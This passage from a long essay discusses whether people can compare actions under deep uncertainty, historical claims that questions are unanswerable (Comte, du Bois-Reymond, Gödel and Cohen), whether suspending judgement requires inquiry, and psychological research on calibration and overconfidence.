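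A judge objected that midpoints can reverse a comparison for irrelevant reasons. Suppose that on four assignments action A is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1, and action B is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoint for A is 0 and the midpoint for B is −1, so A looks better. Now add an event that will happen whichever action one chooses and is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1. The totals for A become 0, −2, 0 and 0, and those for B become −1, −1, 1 and −1. A's midpoint is now −1 and B's is 0, so B looks better. Vinding suggests this may be a reasonable result, because the event changes what one can expect overall, and adds that his general idea does not depend on this formula. He seems right that the sudden loss of all preference is a weakness of the maximality rule. But the reversal is hard to accept, and the midpoint is no easier to justify here than it was as the price of Elga's ticket.

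The other second prize went to a writer with the username Impartial Partially, for defending a version of *bracketing*, which means setting aside the consequences one has no view about and deciding on the basis of the rest. In this version, one asks whether an action would be better or worse for each person affected, and ignores the people for whom one cannot tell. A judge doubted that this would help much with the bednets, because they may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and it is again unclear how those people's interests balance.

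The judges did not award the large prize, which remains open, and said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Since DiGiovanni and a collaborator made up two thirds of the panel, the verdict is weak evidence that the objections fail. Readers had raised concerns about the panel's makeup beforehand, and the organisers replied that they had tried to recruit other experts.

### Where the two sides part

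Nobody in this dispute denies that people must act, or that refusing to choose has consequences. They differ first on whether "more likely", "less likely" and "exactly as likely" are the only possible verdicts on two outcomes. Dickens says he cannot imagine judging neither side stronger without judging them equal. He explains wavering over the pause as the result of each new thought moving his credence further than 6,000 signatures would. DiGiovanni thinks there is a fourth verdict, that one cannot compare the two outcomes.

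Mild sweetening is a good test of which description fits. Someone who is neutral about a fair coin will change their bet on learning that it is very slightly weighted. Someone who would not be moved by a slight new consideration about the pause is probably not treating it like a fair coin. But this describes how people are, and Dickens could say that they ought to be more sensitive to such considerations. DiGiovanni says he offers the example to explain his view, not to prove it.

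They also differ on how far a person may trust a judgement they cannot explain. Chappell and Dickens trust such judgements about the far future because everyone has to trust them elsewhere. DiGiovanni replies that elsewhere the reasons usually favour one answer, even if people find them hard to spell out. His position is strongest where people cannot check their guesses and equally informed people guess in opposite directions. It is weakest when he extends it to every pair of actions, because he then has to be sure that no reasonable weighing of the consequences could ever favour one action over the other, even for a nuclear war.

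Like James, DiGiovanni holds that when evidence cannot settle a forced choice, something other than evidence has to. But James lets it settle what the person believes, while DiGiovanni lets it settle only what they do. The objection to James favours DiGiovanni here, since a person can act without believing. A donor can pay for bednets because children are dying of malaria now, and have no opinion on whether the nets will make the world better over the next thousand years. But if their reason for paying is the nets' effect over those thousand years, they do need an opinion about it.

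## How can one tell that a question cannot be answered, and should one then stop asking?

DiGiovanni claims that nobody can rank two actions by all their consequences, which amounts to calling the question unanswerable. Chappell thought it was too early to stop inquiring. People have made similar claims about other questions, some of them long enough ago that we can check whether they were right.

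### Comte and the stars

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers might determine the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but that "we would never know how to study by any means their chemical composition". *Auguste Comte's Blunder* (Hearnshaw, 2010) translates the passage and traces how astronomers proved him wrong.

Comte reasoned that people can learn about the stars only through "simple visual observations", as quoted in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*. He was nearly right, since nobody could fetch a piece of a star, but he underestimated how much light can reveal. Elements in a hot gas give off light of particular colours, and the same elements in a cooler gas absorb those colours, which leaves dark lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1859, 24 years after Comte's prediction, Gustav Kirchhoff matched dark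 lines in sunlight to sodium. By 1864, William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about 50 stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, four of them mistakenly.

Comte could have found a clue in Joseph Fraunhofer's studies of 1814 and 1823, which had shown that these spectral lines differ from star to star, but Hearnshaw thinks Comte had not read them. He was right, though, that the problem was hard. Astronomers needed about a century after his prediction to work out how much of each element a star contains. When Cecilia Payne estimated the proportions of 18 elements in 1925, she found far more hydrogen and helium than anything else, and doubted her own result.

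Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, collects other warnings against saying "never". The American philosopher Charles Peirce told Comte's story as if the discovery had come before the book reached its readers, though the actual gap was 24 years. Raleigh also repeats the story of Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Such stories show that experts can be wrong about what is possible, but not how often they are, because people remember the predictions that failed and nobody collects the ones that have held up so far.

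### Du Bois-Reymond's riddles and Hilbert's reply

In a lecture at Leipzig in 1872, the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond famously said that scientists facing an ordinary puzzle can say *ignoramus*, "we do not know", but that for two questions they must say *ignorabimus*, "we shall not know". The two questions were what matter and force are, and how matter gives rise to conscious experience. He argued that even a mind that knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain would not understand why those motions come with pain or the smell of a rose.

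In 1880 Emil du Bois-Reymond extended his list to seven "world riddles". He thought three of them insoluble: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He considered the origin of life, the apparent purpose in nature, and the origin of thought and language difficult but soluble, and he was undecided about free will.

His predictions have held up better than Comte's. Natural selection, which he already saw as a promising answer, explains the apparent purpose in nature. Biologists have made progress on the origins of life and language without settling either. Few physicists would now ask about the origin of motion in his terms, because they do not regard rest as the natural state of matter. But nobody knows why the universe began as it did. Physicists know far more about how matter behaves, but he wanted to know what it is apart from its behaviour.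 Philosophers still disagree about that, about why brain processes come with experience, and about free will. After a century and a half, nobody has produced an agreed solution to any of the three riddles he called insoluble.

His argument was also better than Comte's, because he gave a reason why more of the same knowledge would not help. A complete list of the positions and motions of atoms does not seem to contain anything about feelings. But this counts only against explanations of that kind, which he took to be the only kind science could give. Physicists have since given up that picture of matter. To conclude "we shall not know", he also had to claim that no other kind of explanation would ever do better, and his only argument for that was that he could not think of one.

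The mathematician David Hilbert rejected the *ignorabimus* for his own subject. In a lecture in Paris in 1900, he said that mathematicians could settle every definite problem, either by answering it or by proving that it cannot be solved. In a speech at Königsberg in September 1930, he said that Comte had failed to find an unsolvable problem because there are none, and he ended with the words "We must know, we will know". The day before, at a conference in the same city, Kurt Gödel had mentioned a result that made Hilbert's view hard to maintain. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a mechanical rule and is strong enough for arithmetic, there are statements that it can neither prove nor refute.

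### What a proof of unanswerability covers

The best-known natural example is Georg Cantor's *continuum hypothesis*, the first problem on the list that Hilbert drew up in 1900. Mathematicians count two infinite collections as the same size if they can pair off the members with none left over. The even numbers pair off with all the whole numbers (2 with 1, 4 with 2, and so on). Cantor proved that a line has too many points to pair off with the whole numbers. The hypothesis is that every infinite collection of points on the line is the same size as either the whole numbers or the whole line.

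The standard axioms about collections, known as ZFC, do not settle whether the hypothesis is true. In the late 1930s Gödel showed that any universe of collections obeying these axioms contains a smaller one that also obeys them and in which the hypothesis is true, so the axioms cannot refute it. In 1963 Paul Cohen found a way to enlarge such a universe, adding points to the line until collections of intermediate size appear, so the axioms cannot prove it either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe.

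A claim that something cannot be known needs a reason that covers methods nobody has invented yet. "I cannot see how anyone could find out" covers only the methods the speaker has considered. Comte considered only the ways of studying a star that he knew about, so a new method could refute him. Gödel and Cohen's conclusion covers every possible derivation from the axioms of ZFC, so no new argument from those axioms will ever decide the continuum hypothesis.

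But even this proof applies to only one set of axioms. Gödel thought the hypothesis was false and hoped mathematicians would find convincing new axioms to refute it. Some set theorists are still looking for such axioms, while others think there are many equally good universes of collections and no single answer. Someone who accepts the second view has no reason to keep suspending judgement on the hypothesis, because on that view there is no answer to find. Hilbert might also have been content with the result, since under his rule of 1900, proving a problem unsolvable counted as settling it.

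Some proofs rule out a general method but leave each particular question open to other approaches. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can work out, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. This does not mean that there is a particular program for which nobody can find out whether it stops.

### When the evidence is gone

Outside mathematics, the most convincing cases of unanswerable questions involve evidence that no longer exists. Schlick (1935), in *Unanswerable Questions*, asks what Plato did at eight in the morning on his fiftieth birthday, and how much Homer weighed when he wrote the first line of the *Iliad*. Schlick led the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who tied the meaning of a statement to the way one would check it. He held that such questions are unanswerable only by accident, since we know how to weigh a person but nobody happened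 to weigh Homer then. A question would be unanswerable *in principle* if nobody could even describe a way of finding the answer. Schlick thought such a question would have no meaning and so would not be a question at all.

This would eliminate every *ignorabimus*, but there are meaningful claims that nobody could know to be true, even in principle. Raleigh illustrates a theorem by Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch with the example "It is raining and nobody knows that it is raining". This must often have been true, for instance before there were any people. But anyone who knew the whole claim would know that it was raining, which would make the second half false, so although everyone understands the claim, it is logically impossible for anyone to know it.

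Schlick's third example was whether a fish-shaped piece of silver lies on the far side of the Moon. He wrote that people would never travel round the Moon, though he added that this was not impossible in principle. A Soviet probe photographed the far side 24 years later, in 1959, and astronauts flew round the Moon in 1968. Homer's weight is a safer example of an unanswerable question, because reaching the Moon only required better engineering, whereas a new instrument would not help with Homer unless some trace remained to examine.

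Some questions about the past cannot be answered because information about it has to reach people through something physical. Friedman asks how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512. Any light that escaped from his dining room is now more than 500 light years away, and nothing can overtake it, so the count is lost unless someone kept a record that survives. This argument is strong because it relies on a well-tested law and applies to any method of investigation. But it is hard to be sure that no record survives. In 2024, researchers studying a scroll burnt by Vesuvius in AD 79 reported a passage on where in his Academy Plato was buried. People had been unable to read the scroll for centuries and could easily have thought its contents lost.

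The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that nobody can identify a particular scientific question that will never be answered. Future science will use concepts that nobody has yet, just as Aristotle could not have considered quantum electrodynamics, so people today cannot judge what it will be able to explain. Rescher then added that whether there are any such questions is itself something that science will never settle. Raleigh points out that this contradicts his main claim, and turns the mistake into an argument:

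1. Consider the question "Is there a particular factual question that we can identify as one that will never be answered?"
2. Suppose somebody knows that this question will never be answered.
3. It is itself a factual question, because it concerns what inquirers will in fact find out.
4. So this person has identified a factual question that will never be answered, and can therefore answer "yes".
5. The question has then been answered, which contradicts the second step.

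So nobody, by which Raleigh means any inquirer anywhere in the universe at any time, can know that this question will never be answered, even if it never will be. The argument is valid, but it concerns only one peculiar question. Rescher's point about future concepts applies more widely and is persuasive about consciousness or the origin of the universe, where a new theory could change what counts as an explanation. It is much less persuasive about the custard, because a new theory would not bring back the evidence.

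It can be reasonable to have a credence about a question even if it cannot be answered. Evolving Thoughts quotes Dawkins as saying that people who think the question of God's existence is unanswerable in principle should refuse to place themselves anywhere on the scale of probabilities. But nobody will ever count the stars in the galaxy, and it is still sensible to have a credence of 0.5 that their number is even. To justify having no credence, one would also have to show that nothing else, such as a prior probability, favours one credence over another.

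### Is a neutral person still asking?

Agnes, the physicist who concludes in old age that science will never establish what came before the Big Bang, is neutral on the question and has stopped working on it. Friedman argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) that a person is suspending judgement on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it, which seems to rule out a case like hers.

One half of this thesis is that anyone who is inquiring has suspended judgement. Friedman observes that "I know who won the election, but I wonder who won" sounds terrible. A person can know something and still wonder about it, for instance if they spend 20 minutes wondering where their keys are because they have momentarily forgotten that they put them in a tennis bag. But something has gone wrong in such a case. Friedman argues that this is because wondering involves suspending judgement, which conflicts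 with the belief that comes with knowledge.

Critics object that people often check what they already know. Flamini (2024), in *On Interrogative Inquiries Without Suspended Judgement and Doxastic Neutrality*, discusses a surgeon who knows from a patient's file that the left kidney has to come out, but asks a colleague to confirm it before operating. Flamini is not convinced by the example, because the surgeon may only be seeking confirmation that it is the left kidney, and no longer asking which kidney it is. He thinks people who look for evidence against their own beliefs are better counterexamples. This seems right, since someone can seriously test a theory they believe.

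The other half, that anyone who suspends judgement is inquiring, matters more for unanswerable questions. Friedman calls her case for it more speculative. She asks why anyone would suspend judgement at all. Someone with poor evidence should not believe either answer, but they could simply have no belief. Taking up a neutral attitude as well must have some purpose, and she proposes that the purpose is to find out the answer. She adds that the word "suspend" suggests a pause, since officials suspend a match for rain only if they mean to resume it. She also considers the colour of Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari. Once someone learns that he had no Ferrari, it is as inappropriate to suspend judgement about its colour as to wonder about it, which makes sense if suspending judgement is a way of asking.

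None of this is decisive. The person who learns that there was no Ferrari should reject every answer, so they have no reason to be neutral between them, whether or not neutrality involves asking. The rain example fits what McGrath calls putting off judgement, which he distinguishes from agnosticism. He also answers the puzzle differently, arguing that a neutral attitude can be useful to someone who is not inquiring, as a record of how well the evidence supports each answer.

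Archer (2019), in *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions*, makes the most direct objection. Archer argues that someone can be agnostic for lack of evidence and not inquire because they think the question cannot be answered, and that there is nothing wrong with this attitude. Archer (2024), in *Agnosticism and the Inquiring State of Mind*, repeats the objection for someone who *knows* that the question is unanswerable. On Archer's view, agnosticism is the right response to evidence that establishes neither answer, and does not exist for the sake of inquiry.

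### Does the weak sense of "inquiring" help?

When Friedman says that everyone who suspends judgement is inquiring, she means it in a weak sense. The question is on their "research agenda". They aim to know the answer and are at least slightly alert to information that bears on the question, but they may never do anything to find the answer. She describes a detective who has followed every lead about how a thief escaped from a building and expects never to solve the case. The detective can reasonably stay curious. Similarly, a person who knows that there is no more evidence about Henry's custard may still wonder about it. Friedman can therefore say that Archer's agnostic has given up searching but is still asking in this weak sense.

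The detective's curiosity shows only that someone who thinks a question unanswerable may stay curious, whereas her thesis requires that everyone who suspends judgement aims to find out. Friedman also replies that a person with no interest in a question probably has no attitude to it, since people rarely hold attitudes about things they don't care about. That is plausible for someone who loses interest in a question and forgets it, but it does not apply to Agnes, who cares about her question more than almost anyone and has given up trying to answer it because she thinks nobody can. She may wish she knew the answer, but as McGrath says, wishing and hoping are not the same as aiming.

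One could weaken the sense of "inquiring" further and count a person as inquiring if they would pay attention to any new evidence that turned up. Agnes would then qualify, but so would most people who have already made up their minds. Someone who firmly believes that their car is in the garage would still pay attention if the police phoned about it. This version avoids Archer's objection only by making "inquiring" mean little more than being open to evidence.

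Friedman herself suggests another retreat, which is to treat her account as a description of "active suspension", one of several forms of suspending judgement. That seems the best way to read it, because many people who suspend judgement are still asking the question, and her account explains what they are doing.

If a person can be neutral without inquiring, whether to stop asking is a practical matter of how much the answer is worth, how much time and effort the search would take, and how likely it is to succeed. McGrath compares giving up a question to giving up the goal of running a marathon because one is very unlikely to finish, which does not require proof that finishing is impossible. Comte could likewise have reasonably advised the astronomers of 1835 to work on something other than the chemistry of stars, without claiming that it could never be known. He needed that claim only to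 tell them that trying again later would be pointless, and he was wrong about that.

### When better evidence is on its way

Sometimes a person knows that a question will soon be answered, like a patient waiting for a cancer test. McGrath thinks the coming result is a reason to put off judgement, but not a reason to be less confident now. Probability theory supports the point about confidence, because a person's credence now should equal the average of the credences they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a detective is 80 per cent confident that the gardener committed a murder, and a test tomorrow will settle the matter. There is an 80 per cent chance that this credence will rise to 1 and a 20 per cent chance that it will fall to 0. The average is 0.8, so the coming test gives the detective no reason to lower that credence towards 0.5.

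Staffel's *Suspension in Inquiry* uses a similar case to raise a difficulty. Detective Fletcher has a lot of evidence about a murder but has not worked out who did it. DNA results will arrive tomorrow, so she decides to leave the case until then. Her evidence already points to the gardener, and she would see this if she thought about it for another two hours. It seems reasonable for her to be agnostic overnight. But on the traditional view, which McGrath defends, her attitude should fit all the evidence she has, and that evidence supports high confidence in the gardener's guilt.

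Staffel argues that attitudes people hold while still reasoning have to meet different standards from those they reach as a conclusion. On this view, Fletcher's neutrality is reasonable because she has not finished reasoning. Staffel denies that Fletcher is justified merely because she has not yet seen what her evidence shows, since that would also excuse Detective Tupper. He treats his reasoning as finished when he jumps to a conclusion from some of his evidence, ignoring another piece that undermines it because he fails to see its importance.

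The distinction makes the account less simple, because it requires two standards where the traditional view has one, but it explains the two cases well. It also confirms that Fletcher's neutrality would be reasonable without the DNA test, since she could still be agnostic while working through the evidence. The test makes it sensible for her to stop thinking for the night. But if she had to decide this evening whether to arrest the gardener, she would have good reason to spend the two hours.

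## How well does people's confidence match what they know?

Detective Fletcher left her case overnight because she felt she did not yet know who had done it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how far people can trust their feelings of knowing and not knowing. They ask questions with known answers and compare how sure people say they are with how often they are right.

### Measuring calibration

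Suppose a person answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and says how likely each of their answers is to be right, from 50 per cent when they are guessing to 100 per cent when they are certain. A researcher then groups the answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
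| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 100% | 20 | 17 | 85% |

A person is *calibrated* if their stated confidence matches the share of their answers that are right. For example, one person answers 100 questions, 20 of them with 80 per cent confidence. If they were calibrated, 16 of those 20 answers would be right, but only 14 are. Their confidence over all 100 answers averages 72 per cent, but they get 65 right, so they are overconfident by 7 percentage points.

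A shortfall of two answers could easily be bad luck. Someone who has an 80 per cent chance of being right when they are 80 per cent confident will still get 14 or fewer out of 20 such answers right about one time in five. Researchers therefore usually pool the answers of many people.

Being well calibrated is different from knowing a lot. Someone who tosses a coin to answer every question and always says "50 per cent" will be well calibrated without knowing anything. The person in the table was right to think they were guessing when they said 50 per cent, and misjudged what they knew mainly when they felt sure.

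### Certain and wrong

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely their answers were to be right. When people said they were completely certain, they were wrong about 20 per cent of the time.

People may say "100 per cent" loosely, to mean "pretty sure", so the researchers also had people express their confidence as odds. Participants judged which of two causes of death kills more Americans and gave the odds that they were right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 should have been wrong about once in a hundred answers, but they were wrong about 27 times in a hundred. Even at odds of a million to one, they were wrong about one time in ten. They were also willing to risk money on their judgements.

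Another method is to ask people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer, such as a lowest and a highest figure for the length of the Nile. A calibrated person should miss on about one question in ten. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), report that in earlier studies such ranges contained the right answer less than half the time. People could easily avoid most of these misses by admitting how little they know, since someone who has no idea how long the Nile is can answer "100 to 20,000 kilometres".

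### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists had used the word "overconfidence" for several different mistakes, which Moore and Healy separate:

- *Overestimation* is thinking that one did better than one did, like a student who believes they got five questions right and got three.
- *Overplacement* is thinking that one is better than others by more than one is, like a student who expects the top mark in the class when half the class did better.
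- *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's answer is accurate, as with the ranges for the Nile.

Researchers cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision using the two-choice questions. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur has both overestimated their chance of being right and trusted their answer too much. Moore and Healy therefore asked people about their scores on whole quizzes, where someone can be much too sure that they did badly without overestimating their score.

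In one study, 82 people recruited at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh took 18 quizzes of ten questions each, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of science, films, history, sport, geography and music. An easy question might be to name the capital of the United States, and a hard one to name the best-selling album of all time, which was then a collection by the Eagles. Before each quiz, and again after it but before learning their score, participants estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant by dividing 100 per cent among the eleven possible scores from 0 to 10. They could earn up to $25 for ranking well on a quiz and up to $2 for each accurate estimate, so they had a reason to try hard and to report what they thought.

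| Quiz | Average score | Average guess at own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The last column shows how far ahead of the other participant people thought they were, minus how far ahead they really were. On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but underestimated how well they had done compared with others. On easy quizzes, both errors were reversed.

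On hard quizzes, people overestimate how well they did but think they did worse than others. Vanity would explain the first error but not the second, though earlier researchers had often treated overestimation and overplacement as two signs of it. The apparent conflict in earlier research came partly from the choice of tasks. Studies of overestimation tended to use hard trivia questions, while the best-known findings that most people think they are above average concerned easier things, such as driving a car or getting along with others. People think they are below average at hard things such as juggling and riding a unicycle.

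### Why the errors reverse

Moore and Healy explain both errors by how much information people have. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but the quiz is hard and everyone in the class, including the student, scores 2. The student has not seen the score but has the impression of getting about two questions right. A few of the other answers may have been lucky guesses, so the student should settle on a figure between 2 and 5. If they give the impression twice as much weight as the expectation, they will guess (5 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 3.

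The student knows less about how the others did. The quiz seemed hard, but perhaps only because it covered subjects the student is weak on. So when estimating the others' scores, it makes sense to give the original expectation twice as much weight as the impression, for an estimate of (5 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4. The student has overestimated their own score by one point, and also thinks they did one point worse than classmates who got the same score.

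On an easy quiz where everyone scores 8, the same weights lead the student to estimate 7 for themselves and 6 for the others. The student underestimates their own score and wrongly thinks they beat the class.

The quiz results fit this account. For each extra point participants scored, their guess at their own score rose by 0.86 points, and their guess at the other person's score rose by only 0.31. Their expectations before the quiz affected their guesses about others more than their guesses about themselves.

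The reversals therefore do not show that people reason badly. Someone who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would make the same errors on average, because a quiz can be harder than even they expect. Moore and Healy claim only that people's guesses usually fall between what they expected and what they experienced, not that people reason perfectly.

In *The End of Overconfidence*, a review of a later book by Moore, Krueger and Heck show that the pattern can arise from very few psychological assumptions. They simulated 5,000 cases, each with a true score, a guess at that score and a guess at the average person's score. They assumed only that both guesses were loosely related to the true score, that guesses about oneself were more accurate than guesses about others, and that the two guesses tended to rise and fall together. When they averaged the cases at each true score, overestimation and overplacement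 moved in almost exactly opposite directions.

The same account helps to explain an old dispute about smoking. Some studies found that smokers overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer, and others found that smokers think they are at less risk than other smokers. Both findings follow if people tend to overestimate the chance of an uncommon event, and do so even more for others than for themselves.

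### Overprecision

Overprecision did not reverse, appearing on easy, medium and hard quizzes and in guesses about others as well as oneself. For each prediction, Moore and Healy worked out the range of scores to which the participant had given about 90 per cent of the probability. The true score fell inside that range 73 per cent of the time. The figure was 55 per cent before the quiz, when participants knew least, and about 86 per cent after it, which was still significantly too low.

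The account that explains the reversals does little to explain why people are too precise, as Moore and Healy admit. Krueger and Heck suggest that overprecision may also be partly statistical. Researchers usually ask for 90 per cent ranges, and if people's sense of their own accuracy is only weakly correlated with their actual accuracy, very high confidence will tend to be too high. Krueger and Heck expect that ranges meant to contain the truth half the time would be too wide. But Moore and Healy also checked ranges of 50, 60, 70 and 80 per cent, and found overprecision there too. The amount of overprecision researchers find depends on how they ask the question, but the variations that Moore and Healy review reduced it without reversing it.

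People in the experiment did have some sense of how reliable their guesses were. Those who gave wider ranges for their own scores made less accurate guesses on average.

### Did the researchers pick tricky questions?

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that much of the overconfidence psychologists were finding came from their preference for questions with surprising answers. Quiz writers have the same preference. They are more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which most people get wrong, than whether Berlin is farther north than Rome.

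Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that people who don't know an answer look for a clue. A German who doesn't know which of two West German cities is larger might ask whether only one of them has a football team in the top division. When the researchers checked all such pairs of larger cities, the city with the team was bigger 91 per cent of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience can reasonably be about 91 per cent confident in the clue. But if a researcher picks pairs in which the clue fails, the person relying on it will look badly overconfident, even though they have judged correctly how reliable it usually is.

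To test this, the researchers gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. For the other, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs.

On the general-knowledge questions, the students were 66.7 per cent confident on average and 52.9 per cent correct, an overconfidence of 13.8 percentage points. On the questions about cities they were 70.8 per cent confident and 71.7 per cent correct, so the overconfidence disappeared. Warning half the students beforehand that people tend to overestimate their knowledge made no difference. Offering a prize of 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance had no effect either, except to make some students slightly more confident but no more accurate.

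After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions they were off by only about one. This looks much better than their confidence in single answers, which implied 33 right out of 50 when there were about 26. Gigerenzer and colleagues infer that people judge single answers and whole series in different ways. But on the city questions, the students estimated about 27 out of 50 when they had got about 36 right. They seem to have expected to get roughly half right on any quiz, which happened to be true of the general-knowledge set. This fits Moore and Healy's account, in which people's estimates stay too close to what they expected beforehand.

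Critics replied that the randomly chosen city questions were easier, and that this alone might explain why the overconfidence disappeared. Psychologists already knew about the *hard-easy effect*, in which people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) collected the results of earlier studies in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. In 95 sets of questions that researchers had picked, people were on average 73 per cent confident and 64 per cent correct. In 35 sets that researchers had drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries of the world, people were again 73 per cent confident, but 72 per cent correct. The critics were partly right, because the random sets were easier. But the choice of questions still mattered when Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets, with 65 per cent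 correct in both groups. Overconfidence was 10 points on the picked questions and 5 on the random ones.

Juslin and colleagues also argue that much of the hard-easy effect is an artefact of the method, partly because the confidence scale runs only from 50 to 100 per cent. If people get half the answers right, their average confidence cannot be too low, and if they get every answer right, it cannot be too high.

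Luck can also produce a hard-easy effect. Suppose someone has a 75 per cent chance of being right on each question and always says "75 per cent". On one test of 20 questions they get 14 right, which is 70 per cent, and look overconfident by 5 points. On another they get 16 right and look underconfident by 5 points. The test with the lower score counts as the hard one, so they seem overconfident on the hard test and underconfident on the easy one, though they judged their chances correctly on both.

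In 17 of their own randomly drawn sets, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence rose by about 6 points for each 10-point drop in the share of right answers. After they corrected for these two causes, the rise was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) showed mathematically that all types of judges will show the effect in almost all circumstances, so researchers can learn little about how people think from finding it.

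### What survived the critique

The critique accounts for much of the overconfidence in two-choice quizzes, but Harvey (1997), reviewing the debate, concluded that some remains after researchers have corrected the choice of questions. Even on the randomly drawn German cities, the students were right only 91 per cent of the time when they said they were completely certain, though this was much better than the 72 per cent on the general-knowledge questions. The critique by Juslin and colleagues also concerned only questions with two possible answers, so it does not explain overprecision in ranges.

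The questions on which people wonder whether to have an opinion are more like a set that a quiz writer has picked than a random sample, so the city questions are not the better model of ordinary life. People argue about whether a policy works, or whether a suspect is guilty, because the usual clues conflict or point the wrong way. Someone who is well calibrated about everyday matters may therefore be quite overconfident about disputed ones.

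### Economists and chess players

In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, economists predict figures such as growth and inflation and estimate the probability of different ranges. Nobody picks these questions to mislead them. Campbell and Moore (2024) examined more than 16,000 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* and found that forecasters were on average 53 per cent confident but right 23 per cent of the time.

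These forecasts are not fully independent, because a financial crisis or a pandemic makes nearly every forecaster miss at once. A few bad years could therefore account for many of the errors. But forecasters know that such shocks happen, and a calibrated forecaster should allow for them by spreading their probability over a wider range of outcomes.

Tournament chess players have good evidence of their own ability, because each has an Elo rating, a public number that rises when they win and falls when they lose. For a study published in 2025, Patrick Heck and colleagues asked about 3,000 players to rate their own ability and compared the answers with their official ratings. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, players rated themselves 89 points above their official ratings on average. Under the Elo formula, a player 89 points stronger than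 an opponent should score about 63 per cent in games between them, so a typical player expected to do clearly better than an equally rated opponent.

The players might have been improving and their ratings might not have caught up, but when Heck and colleagues looked again a year later, only about 11 per cent of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most and the strongest were more accurate, which resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect. Moore and Healy's account partly predicts this, because weak players' guesses should be pulled up towards the average. But strong players' guesses should also be pulled down, so the errors should roughly cancel out. The average overestimate of 89 points is therefore better evidence of real overconfidence than the pattern among weak players.

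### Does feedback or training help?

The chess players are surprising because some other people who get regular feedback are well calibrated. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year.

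Experiments with feedback have had mixed results. In *Overconfidence*, researchers told people immediately whether each of their answers to general-knowledge questions was right. Among 150 people, this feedback had no significant effect. Calibration on the hard questions improved later in the test, which the researchers attributed to people monitoring their own performance.

Moore and Healy's participants learned their score after each of the 18 quizzes, but their errors in guessing their own scores did not steadily shrink. On Moore and Healy's account this is to be expected, because a score shows how hard that quiz was but not how hard the next one will be.

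Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had more success with intensive training. In their first experiment, people made 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Their calibration improved considerably, nearly all of it between the first and second sessions. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same result. But the skill carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

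Niu and Harvey (2022) found that feedback on a forecasting task reduced overconfidence, and that the effect lasted after the feedback stopped (cited in Binnendyk and Pennycook, 2024, *Individual differences in overconfidence*).

The results are probably mixed partly because people received different kinds of feedback. A single wrong answer does not show that someone was too confident, since even a calibrated person gets a fifth of their 80 per cent answers wrong. Overconfidence becomes visible only when someone collects many such answers and counts how many were right, as in the table of 100 answers. Weather forecasters state probabilities every day, and others can compare these with what happened. Chess players learn exactly how often they win, but usually nobody asks them to predict it and then checks the prediction.

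Another remedy is to look for reasons why one might be wrong before settling on an answer. Krueger and Heck endorse Moore's advice to imagine other outcomes and what other people would think. They also report that people become less overprecise when they learn to spread their probability over all the possible outcomes, as Moore and Healy's participants did. They add that someone who feels either extremely sure or hopeless should usually move some way towards the middle. Moving towards the middle is sensible when a person has no idea how hard the task is, but doing so for every question would make them less accurate about things they do know, such as the capital of their own country.

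### Are some people overconfident in general?

If overconfidence were a stable trait, people could test themselves once and correct all their later judgements by the same amount. It is hard to tell whether it is stable, because a person's overconfidence on any task depends partly on how good they are at it. Someone who knows a lot about baseball and little about geography may look overconfident only about geography.

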